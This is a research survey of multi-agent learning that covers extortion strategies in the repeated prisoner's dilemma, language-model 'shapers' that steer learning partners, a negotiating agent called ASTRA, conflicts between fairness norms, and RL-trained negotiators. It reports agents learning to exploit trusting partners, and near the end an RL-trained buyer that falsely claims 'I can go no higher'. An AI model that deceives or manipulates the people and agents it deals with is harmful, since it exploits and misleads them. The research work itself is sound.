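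The learned-exploiter test also leaves out partners who shape the agent's learning, because the agent was frozen. An agent that keeps learning after deployment faces this additional risk. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to influence how their opponents learn, and these shapers steered other language models toward outcomes that favored the shapers in several repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

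By the end of fifty matches of the prisoner's dilemma against Lee and colleagues' own agent, an ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how the agent changed over time. The same agent reached 99.8% mutual cooperation with copies of itself, so a test using only copies would have made it look like an almost perfect cooperator.

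## Inferring the partner's type from its behaviour, and the risk of extortion

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. An agent could infer a partner's type from its moves and play whatever works best against that type, instead of using one strategy with everyone. The language models in the car sale formed accurate beliefs about their partner but failed to use them. Small networks can learn to use what they infer. However, an agent that adapts to its partner also gives that partner a way to steer it.

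### Partners without labels

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained such agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents are small sequence models, not language models. Each is a network that reads the game so far, summarises it in 128 numbers, and chooses the next move. A game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players earn 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1.

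Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that Weis and colleagues drew at random for each game. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no label identifying which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the agent learned to predict how games unfold, simulated the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and favoured the move with the better predicted outcome. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, although each was rewarded only for its own points.

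Two further experiments each removed one part of the setup. In the first, the agent knew from the start of every game whether its partner was another learner and, if not, the partner's five probabilities. In the second, the agents trained only with other learners. In both experiments, the learners ended up in mutual defection.

The extra information destroyed cooperation because an agent that knows its partner's type can learn a separate policy for each type, and its policy for other learners need not respond to anything they do. Self-interested training then pulls that policy toward defection, as it usually does in this game. An agent that isn't told the type starts each game unsure and has to adjust its play to its partner's moves. Its partner can therefore influence how it plays later in the game, which gives the partner a reason to cooperate now. In the second experiment there were no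 fixed strategies to tell apart, so the agents had little reason to become responsive.

Responsiveness alone does not produce fair cooperation. Weis and colleagues argue that it first makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, and that cooperation emerges when two agents try to extort each other.

### The arithmetic of extortion

Extortion has a precise meaning here. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Write X for the extorter's average, Y for the partner's, and P for the payoff from mutual defection. The relation is

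X − P = k × (Y − P).

If k is 3, the extorter gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every one that its partner gains.

The standard example uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. The extorter only needs to remember the previous round. These probabilities enforce a factor of 3:

| Previous round | Extorter's chance of cooperating |
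|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter moves between the first and third rows. It stops cooperating with probability 2/13 and resumes with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter earns 3 points in seven rounds and 5 in four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains above 1 are about 0.91 and 2.73, so the extorter gains three times as much as the partner, as required.

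The same calculation for other partners gives the following averages.

| Partner's strategy | Extorter | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tit-for-tat ends up in mutual defection against an extorter because it also forces a relation between the two players' scores. It never leaves more than one betrayal unreturned, so both players average the same score over a long game. Equal averages satisfy the extorter's relation only if both are 1. A reciprocator thus avoids extortion, but scores 0.91 points a round less than it could have by giving in.

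An agent that keeps adjusting its play to raise its own payoff will give in to an extorter. Its payoff is highest when it always cooperates, so it ends up playing like an unconditional cooperator and gets 1.91 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson conclude that an adapting player's best response is to give in, and that only a player with a theory of its opponent's mind can do better. Such a player can see that refusing lowers its own payoff by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73, and may hold out until the extorter offers better terms. The game then resembles a one-sided negotiation in which one party names a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, as when a bargainer faces a demand for 90 of the 100 dollars.

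Extortion is also hard to recognize from play. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition requires an exact algebraic relation between the extorter's probabilities. A partner sees only moves, so it has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of rounds.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested this vulnerability to extortion. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, until it could find a good reply to each one within a game. They then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms and took the larger share of the points.

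The new agent averaged about 1.25 points a round with standard reinforcement learning and about 0.9 with the predictive method. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point a round. An agent can average at most 1.5 while leaving its partner at least the mutual-defection payoff, by defecting every other round while the partner always cooperates. The predictive extorter earned more than its victim but less than it would have from steady mutual cooperation. However, the frozen agent needs some rounds to adapt, so full cooperation from the start may not have been available. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether the predictive method makes agents harder to exploit or merely finds weaker exploiters. They also suspect that the standard method found a more complicated adversarial strategy than plain extortion, because the agent's gains rose and fell irregularly over the game.

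Next, they set two of these extorters against each other and let both keep learning. Two of Press and Dyson's extorters would lock each other into defection, because each enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible for both only if neither gains anything. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies in evolving populations, reports Adami and Hintze's related finding that the family of strategies that includes extortion is generally unstable in such populations, but can work for a player that identifies its opponents and treats its own kind differently.

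The learned extorters could still adapt, and because each rewarded the other a little for cooperating, each did better by cooperating somewhat more. The agents first became more cooperative within single games, and training then built this change into their weights. With the predictive method, they came to cooperate. With standard reinforcement learning, they moved toward cooperation at first, but some of the five runs fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

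The mixed training pool combines these steps. Playing against fixed strategies keeps the agent adaptive, the other learners learn to extort adaptive agents, and their attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation. Play partway through training is consistent with this account: two learners each tried to extort the other in the early rounds, and their cooperation rose afterward.

### Strangers and harmless partners

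Since Weis and colleagues drew the fixed strategies at random from a continuous range, almost every strategy an agent faced was new to it. The agents' ability to find a good reply within a game therefore extends to held-out partners, at least to those that look back only one round. There is less evidence about unfamiliar learners. The agents that cooperated had trained together, so their cooperation does not show how either would perform against a learner from another training run. The extortion test used an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies. The final cooperative agent may be harder to exploit, because it spent half its training with partners that tried to extort it.

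The method tends to make agents exploit harmless partners, because training rewards best replies and the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time. Most random strategies are nearly as exploitable. If a partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, then cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 2 × (p − q) points on average in the next round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than one half, which happens one time in eight if p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This figure is only a rough guide, because the strategies in the pool also respond to their own last move, but it suggests that defection is usually the best reply to the fixed strategies, which make up half the pool. Partway through training, the agents were defecting at a high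 rate once they had identified a partner as a fixed strategy other than tit-for-tat.

In the three tests for a conciliatory agent, the agents cooperate with the learners they trained with and limit their losses to fixed defectors, but they take as much as a trusting partner allows, so their cooperation depends on the partner's ability to resist.

The fixed length of the games is a further limitation. When players know which round is the last, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game because networks this small do not exploit the ending, but a language model that can count the remaining rounds might exploit it.

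Weis and colleagues nonetheless think the approach could extend to larger models, because these already adapt to what they read and train on diverse material. Piche and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since playing against their own earlier versions did not make their language agents cooperate without the added Advantage Alignment term. But an agent's earlier versions vary much less than random strategies do.

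### Language models that steer a learning partner

The frozen agent in the extortion test adapted only within a game. If a developer keeps training an agent on its own encounters, the agent also changes between games, and a partner can exploit those changes too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* shows this with a method called ShapeLLM and the small Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues also used.

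The method trains two copies of the model. The first, an ordinary learner, updates its weights after every 20-round game to score more points per game. The second, the shaper, updates only after a series of five games, to score more over the whole series. The learner changes several times during a series, so training rewards the shaper for moves that lose it points now but make the learner easier to exploit later. The shaper also receives a running count of all the outcomes in the series, while the learner receives only the outcome of the last round.

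The table gives average points per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

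In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited the learner more than an extorter could. An extorter has to leave its partner at least the 1 point that each player gets from mutual defection, which caps the extorter's own average at about 3.67 in this version of the game. The shaper averaged more than that, and the learner scored far less than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper had in effect trained the learner to cooperate unconditionally. It cut its own cooperation sharply at first, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of what was left.

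Extra information does not explain the shaper's advantage. When the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of the outcomes in the current game, each learner still ended at 1 point. Rewording the prompt weakened the shaper's advantage in one case but did not remove it. With the payoffs laid out as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

The researchers also varied the learner's initial rate of cooperation. Learners that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points a round, respectively. These differences are tiny, but they fit the training histories, in which shapers cut their cooperation faster against the more cooperative learners and had to encourage initially uncooperative ones for longer before exploiting them. Starting out conciliatory therefore did not protect the learner, and if anything allowed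 the shaper to exploit it sooner.

The same technique can also help a partner. In the stag hunt, nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on the safe option that pays both sides little, whereas every pair with a shaper learned to coordinate on the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6 increased the learner's score from 1 point a round to 2.86, even though the learner's own payoffs for each outcome stayed the same. The learner gained because the shaper now had an incentive to teach it to cooperate and to keep cooperating in return.

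They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points. Like other agents trained on summed rewards, the shaper then has no reason to withhold cooperation, so in equilibrium it cooperates and the learner defects. The reward of 6 points works better because the shaper gets it only if the learner cooperates too.

The researchers trained a new shaper for each learner, and sometimes adjusted the training settings as well, so these results don't show that a shaper can handle a learner it wasn't trained against. The experiments show a weakness in agents that keep learning, and a developer can prevent this particular kind of exploitation by freezing the agent's weights. But a frozen language model still adapts to what happens in the conversation, and Weis and colleagues' extorters exploited that kind of adaptation. The reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested mostly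 refused to give in to extortionate partners, but refusing lowered their own payoffs, as it does for tit-for-tat.

### Reading a negotiator's offers

A bargaining agent has to infer both what its partner wants and how willing the partner is to give way. In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) built a negotiating agent that handles these separately and leaves the arithmetic to a conventional program. The agent runs on GPT-4o without special training and negotiates over how to divide camping supplies that each side values differently.

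The agent first asks what its partner prefers. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's priorities are the opposite of its own, and it revises its estimate as further messages and offers come in. It then compares the partner's last two offers. It classes the partner as generous if the latest offer leaves the partner with fewer points than the one before, greedy if it leaves the partner with more, and neutral if the offer is unchanged.

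This reading sets a number λ between 0 and 1. A solver then looks for the division that maximizes

own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points,

subject to a cap on the agent's own points. In practice the agent chose a λ of about 0.9 for greedy partners, which nearly ignores their interests, and about 0.3 for generous ones. The solver repeats the search with nearby settings to produce several candidate offers. The agent picks among them by estimating how likely the partner is to accept and how well each offer fits its current tactic.

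The resulting agent reciprocated, giving up 2.3 points on average after a generous move and almost nothing after a greedy or neutral one. It also walks away if the partner makes no concession for three turns in a row, or if the partner twice offers less than the agent would get by walking away, despite a warning.

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations for each pairing. The ordinary partner in the table is GPT-4o without an assigned personality. Of the other two partners, one was prompted to be greedy and the other to be fair-minded. The agent's score comes first in each pair.

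| Agent | Partner | Scores in completed deals | Failed talks | Scores in all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ASTRA | Ordinary | 20.75, 16.83 | 4% | 20.12, 16.36 |
| With ASTRA | Ordinary | 24.31, 14.50 | 16% | 21.22, 12.98 |
| With ASTRA | Greedy | 24.33, 16.20 | 85% | 7.90, 6.68 |
| With ASTRA | Fair-minded | 25.24, 13.92 | 35% | 18.16, 10.80 |

Kwon and colleagues judge the method by completed deals, where it adds 3.6 points against the ordinary partner. This excludes the talks in which firmness failed to produce a deal. Across all talks, the gain is only 1.1 points, and the partner loses 3.4.

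The agent rarely reached a deal with greedy partners. The averages imply that a failed negotiation is worth 5 points to each side, so in most of these talks the agent accepted 5 points rather than concede. It may have walked away from acceptable deals, because the rule about three turns without a concession applies even to offers worth more than 5. Kwon and colleagues defend such exits partly on the grounds that they help the agent's reputation and future bargaining, which simulations of separate negotiations cannot measure. This argument has some merit, since greedy partners averaged 6.68 points and ordinary ones 12.98. The simulated partners followed a prompt and could not learn, but a partner that could would have a strong reason to moderate its demands.

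The agent had no training partners, so every partner was in a sense unfamiliar. Kwon and colleagues also tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and report consistent results. They did not train a partner to exploit it, but its rules suggest how one might. The agent judges a partner's stance by the change between two offers, and when choosing tactics it gave this more weight than whether the offer was fair. A partner could therefore open with an outrageous demand and retreat in small steps. The agent would treat each step as generous and reset its count of turns without a concession, even while the proposed terms stayed lopsided. This pattern is not unusual, since the agent itself opens high and concedes gradually.

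The failures in talks with fair-minded partners were the hardest to justify. More than a third of these talks broke down, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the partners holding rigidly to the deal they considered fair. In a separate run with the ordinary partner, an older kind of negotiator trained by reinforcement learning reached a deal every time and left each side with about 19 points. If the fair-minded partners wanted a similar deal, the ASTRA agent could have accepted it every time and earned slightly more than its average of 18.16. Its firmness would then have gained its owner nothing and left a well-meaning partner about 8 points worse off.

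## Cooperative agents that disagree about what is fair

The ASTRA agent's hard bargaining may have caused its failed talks with fair-minded partners. But two agents can also fail to agree when neither is greedy, if their developers trained them to follow different ideas of fairness. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and tested it in 2021 with small learning agents.

### Several ways to cooperate

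The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. Mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff and produces the largest total, so an agent that values equality and one that values the total want the same outcome. A bargaining problem has several outcomes that could count as cooperation. Under Stastny and colleagues' definition, each of these is an equilibrium and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse.

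Bach or Stravinsky, the game about choosing a concert, is the simplest example. If going to Bach together pays the players 3 and 2 and going to Stravinsky together pays them 2 and 3, they can toss a coin. Every rule that treats the players impartially recommends this, because it gives them equal expected payoffs without reducing the total. The study uses a lopsided version, in which the first player's payoff comes first:

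| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A reasonable principle supports each option in the table above. Bach produces the largest total payoff, 5. Stravinsky gives the players equal payoffs and the highest minimum payoff. A coin toss between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes their product, a standard John Nash proposed in 1950. A rule that ranks outcomes in this way is called a welfare function. Impartial welfare functions still exclude some demands. If one concert gave payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gave 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher, and a player who insisted on it would be greedy.

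Punishment can make such a disagreement worse. Suppose two agents can do a joint job each day, earning the first 4 points and the second 1. The second can instead work alone and earn 3 while the first earns nothing. Either agent can block all work for a day. An agent that maximizes the total payoff would choose the joint job every day. One that equalizes payoffs would choose to alternate joint and solo days, so that each agent averages 2 points.

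Suppose the first agent seeks the largest total, the second seeks equality, and each responds to a breach of its own norm by blocking the next day. On day 1 they do the joint job. On day 2 the second agent works alone, as its norm requires. The first agent treats this as defection, because its partner gained 2 points by leaving the joint job, and blocks day 3. The second agent has followed its own norm, so it treats the blocking as defection and blocks day 4, and the retaliation continues.

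| Norms over ten days | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both seek the largest total | 40 | 10 |
| Both seek equal payoffs | 20 | 20 |
| Each enforces its own norm | 4 | 4 |

Both agents would have done better by accepting the other's norm.

### A retaliator with one idea of cooperation

The study builds on the reciprocator that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested in Coins. They designed it to be nice, provokable and forgiving: it starts by cooperating, retaliates when a partner exploits it, and then tries to restore cooperation.

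They train it in self-play under two different rewards. Rewarding each copy with the sum of both players' points produces a cooperative policy, and rewarding it with its own points produces a defecting one. In the actual game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, the agent simulates how the game would continue from that move and from the cooperative one. It then calculates a debit:

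debit = partner's expected reward after the actual move − partner's expected reward after the cooperative move.

Once the debits add up to more than its threshold, the agent defects until the partner has lost more than α times what the partner gained by defecting, where α is greater than 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, compared with mutual cooperation, the partner gains 1 point from a defection and loses 2 points in a round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough for any α below 2. The agent then cooperates again whatever its partner did during the punishment, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first.

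Because the agent measures gains instead of comparing moves, it tolerates harmless differences in how its partner plays. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that defected permanently once its partner made any move its own cooperative policy would not have made. In Coins, this agent earned only 2 points with a copy of itself, compared with 63 for the reciprocator, because it mistook unfamiliar moves for defection.

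However, the method assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the total in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that without this assumption, agents must also agree on how to split the gains, and they leave that problem unsolved.

### What happened when separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues modified the reciprocator so that its cooperative policy could maximize any welfare function. They used two welfare functions, the sum of both payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. They also tested LOLA, an opponent-shaping method that, like Advantage Alignment, has no explicit welfare function.

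*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives exact payoffs for lopsided Bach or Stravinsky. The table shows average points per round over 40 training runs or pairings.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both seek the largest total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
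| Both seek the largest total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both averse to inequality, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma, but lost about half their points when paired in Bach or Stravinsky. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky, and some on alternating between them. Agents can therefore end up with incompatible norms even if nobody chose a norm for them.

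The reciprocators did well with strangers who shared their norm and earned nothing with those who did not. This held for every combination of norms, including pairs in which each agent held out for the concert its partner preferred. These pairings failed because each agent kept choosing the concert its norm favored, not because the agents retaliated. A partner gains nothing by going to a different concert, so no debit builds up to trigger retaliation.

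Retaliation did play a part in the second game, a version of Coins. The two players must collect some coins together, which benefits one player more than the other, but a player can take other coins alone. The inequality-averse norm lets the player who gains less take some of these solo coins. The reciprocators sometimes treated this as defection and punished it, as in the ten-day example.

Agents did not always learn the welfare function they were trained on. In Bach or Stravinsky, some runs meant to maximize the total payoff produced the equal outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. In the coin game, most LOLA runs favored equality, so those agents provide little evidence about what happens when norms conflict.

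### Agents that accept more than one norm

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The agent starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If it detects that its partner is following a different norm rather than defecting, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only what it still judges to be defection.

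Suppose two agents accept the same two norms, choose between them at random, and choose again after each round in which their choices differ. Their choices differ half the time, so on average they waste one round, which is a small loss in a long game.

In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two lists had no norm in common. The next table shows the results for the coin game. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two norms, and 0 means complete failure.

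| First agent accepts | Second accepts largest total only | Second accepts less inequality only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Most of the lost cooperation returned when one agent accepted both norms. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent did so, and to 0.91 when the first did.

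When the two norms were swapped, the same disagreement did almost no harm, and the score was 0.92. The ten-day example suggests why. If the first agent wanted equality and the second wanted the largest total, the second would do the joint job every day and never claim its solo days, so the first would have nothing to punish. If this explanation is right, the conflict in the coin game is damaging when each agent's norm favors that agent. Self-interested developers would be most likely to choose such norms.

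### What flexibility costs

Unlike the coin-game scores, the working draft's results for a simple protocol in Bach or Stravinsky show which side gave way. Each agent announces the norms it accepts, and the protocol picks one at random from those they share. If they share none, each agent follows a default policy. The table shows the results when each agent accepts either both norms or only its favorite.

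| | Second insists on less inequality | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| First insists on largest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents average 3 and 1.5 points. Each can do better by removing the norm it likes less from its list, which raises the first agent's payoff to 4 or the second's to 2. If both do this, they get nothing. (The draft's text gives these payoffs as 1.0 and 0.3, but its table gives zeros.) The protocol does not check whether an agent would apply a norm that lowered its own payoff, so an agent can announce a norm purely because it gives that agent more points.

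Choosing a list is therefore a game of chicken, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also compares to incompatible commitments. In two equilibria, only one agent insists, a different one in each. In a third, each agent insists with probability one third, so in one encounter in nine both insist and get nothing.

This exploitation is milder than in the prisoner's dilemma. A flexible agent that meets a stubborn partner still earns 1 or 2 points, which is more than it would get by being stubborn too. But its willingness to adapt gives the partner a reason to be stubborn. The risk grows as the agent's list of acceptable norms gets longer, and an agent that accepted every Pareto-optimal outcome would have to take whichever one its partner insisted on. Limiting the list to norms that some impartial rule supports would at least exclude demands like the split of 1 and 11.

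Stastny and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that better design cannot fully remove this trade-off. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium and each agent holds to the norm that favors it. When the second agent follows its own norm, the first agent's best reply is to follow that norm too, and the same applies in reverse. Neither agent can therefore earn more than it would under its partner's norm, which is 2 points for the first agent and 1 for the second. Two flexible agents exceed both limits, but only because neither plays its best reply, which makes them exploitable.

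Tossing a coin does not settle a disagreement about fairness, because the agents may disagree about the odds. The developers could agree on a norm in advance, and the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests they coordinate on bargaining standards. According to the working draft, full coordination is likely to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

The experiments also assume that each agent knows its partner's payoffs. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, considers agents that have different estimates of the payoffs. In one example, a version of chicken, both agents take the aggressive option a quarter of the time when they act on their own estimates. They can instead report their estimates and play according to the average, but then each has a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, the agents refuse to cooperate when their reports differ too much, so some honest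 disagreements also prevent cooperation.

### Has anyone tested this with language models?

No published experiment appears to have paired language agents trained to follow conflicting norms of fairness and measured what each side earned. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources. They gave one agent documents setting out an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favor certain demographic groups, so the study did not test two fair-minded agents with rival norms. The first agent made the biased partner discriminate less but did not fully convert it. Agents also did not consistently follow their assigned framework, so a test of rival norms would first have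 to check that each agent followed its own.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes closer in one respect because it trained language models on 25 pairs of opposed values. A judge model checked whether the two agents had agreed on a shared plan, but agreement alone does not show which side conceded.

Other studies use suitable games without giving the agents rival norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models cooperate readily in the prisoner's dilemma but that "the picture reverses" in Bach or Stravinsky. One proposed remedy is to have the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Affonso included Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 10 and 7 for one option and 7 and 10 for the other. Because this version is symmetric, it tests coordination but not conflict between impartial norms. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language models based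 on the board game Diplomacy, is another possible setting. In one small version, two players border the same neutral province, and the two efficient equilibria differ in who gets it.

There is some evidence that models rely on equal division to different degrees. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language agents shared resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for the same amount in 15.9% of rounds with Sonnet 4.5 and in 10.7% with GPT-5 Mini. Across all models, almost half of these equal splits had a worse joint result than was possible. An agent that defaults to equal splits might therefore clash with one that seeks the best joint result, even if no developer intended either norm.

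## Negotiators trained for their own profit

A developer can also protect an agent by rewarding it only for what it wins, so that it never learns to make concessions without getting something in return. When Piche and colleagues did this in social dilemmas, their models became greedy toward everyone. In bargaining, unlike in those games, a partner can refuse a bad offer and leave both sides with nothing. Even a selfish negotiator therefore has a reason to offer enough for its partner to accept, but it can learn this only from partners who refuse bad offers.

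### A training partner who refuses

Negotiation researchers used to train a small network to imitate human negotiators, then train a copy of it to improve its own score against the original. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that the copy learned to make demands but not to compromise.

The agents chatted with a partner about how to divide books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. Each player could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if the talks failed. About 80% of the human talks that the network learned to imitate had ended in a deal, so it agreed to almost anything. In one dialogue, it accepted a split that gave it 0 points and its opponent 8. An agent that practices against such a partner never learns that a demand can fail. When two agents trained this way negotiated with each other, they kept repeating their demands.

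Chawla and colleagues therefore varied both the reward and the training partner. The selfish reward was the agent's own points, and the fair reward subtracted from them three quarters of the gap between the two players' points, whichever player was ahead. The training partner was the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent. Talks that reached 20 messages counted as failures. The two rewards and three partners produced six agents, each of which then negotiated with about 100 people. The averages below count failed talks as zero.

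| Agent's reward | Training partner | Failed talks | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |

The first three agents had the same reward, but the one that had practiced on a selfish partner failed in talks with people about half as often as the other two, or less. People also earned more points with it than with any other agent.

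In completed deals, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28, but failed talks erased this advantage, and the six agents' overall scores did not differ significantly. The two selfish agents that had practiced on softer partners tended to exploit the fair agents, a weakness that appeared only when the agents played one another. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against a variety of partners, but the training became unstable.

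### A buyer rewarded for what it saves

The agent in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is a buyer built on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. Its reward for a completed purchase is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price it pays and C the seller's cost. The researchers limit R to the range from −1 to 1. Talks that end without a deal earn 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the talks end at once and it receives −1.

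One of the test products is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The buyer earns a reward of 0 for paying $56 and about 0.79 for paying $30. If the seller's cost were $70 instead, no price would suit both sides, and the buyer would earn −1 for buying at $70 and 0 for walking away. The reward that taught Bergemann and colleagues' agents to accept bad deals did not distinguish between walking away and buying at a loss.

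The buyer trained on 802 Amazon products against a seller that ran on the same Qwen model. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from that kind of mistake. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds, and each of the 60 training iterations contained 512 negotiations. The researchers describe four phases:

- **Iterations 0–12.** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It now learned to open much lower, and its savings rose.
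- **Iterations 12–20.** Its opening offers became so low that sellers kept walking away. The deal rate hit its lowest point, and the reward stalled because the many failures offset a few excellent bargains.
- **Iterations 20–30.** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
- **Iterations 30–60.** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

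The 2023 agents did not learn the lesson of the second phase when they practiced on the imitator. The researchers attribute the fourth phase to persuasion, which is harder to establish. In the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer offered $10 and the seller replied that it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30 and claimed "I can go no higher," which was false because it still had $26 of its budget left. The seller accepted. The final price was the figure that the seller had named in its first reply, so the low opening offer may explain most of the result. Nobody tested the same offers with neutral wording, which would separate the effect of the words from that of the numbers.

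### Hostile and unfamiliar sellers

The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products. One seller was told to beg, another to insult the buyer, and a third to refuse almost every offer. All three ran on the Qwen model that had played the seller in training, so only their manner was new. Another seller was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the buyer had never faced. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also played the buyer. Its reasoning was set to high in both roles.

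| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4 buyer's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | 40.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 91.4% |

(For the GPT-5.4 buyer, the paper's appendix gives higher rewards of 0.227 against the insulting seller and 0.026 against the unyielding one. The trained buyer leads on either set of figures.)

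Other large models did worse than GPT-5.4 with the neutral seller. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, earned 0.342, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning earned 0.324. The untrained Qwen buyer earned 0.013. It was also easy to exploit, offering more than its budget in 37% of talks with the unyielding seller. Training cut that rate to about 1%.

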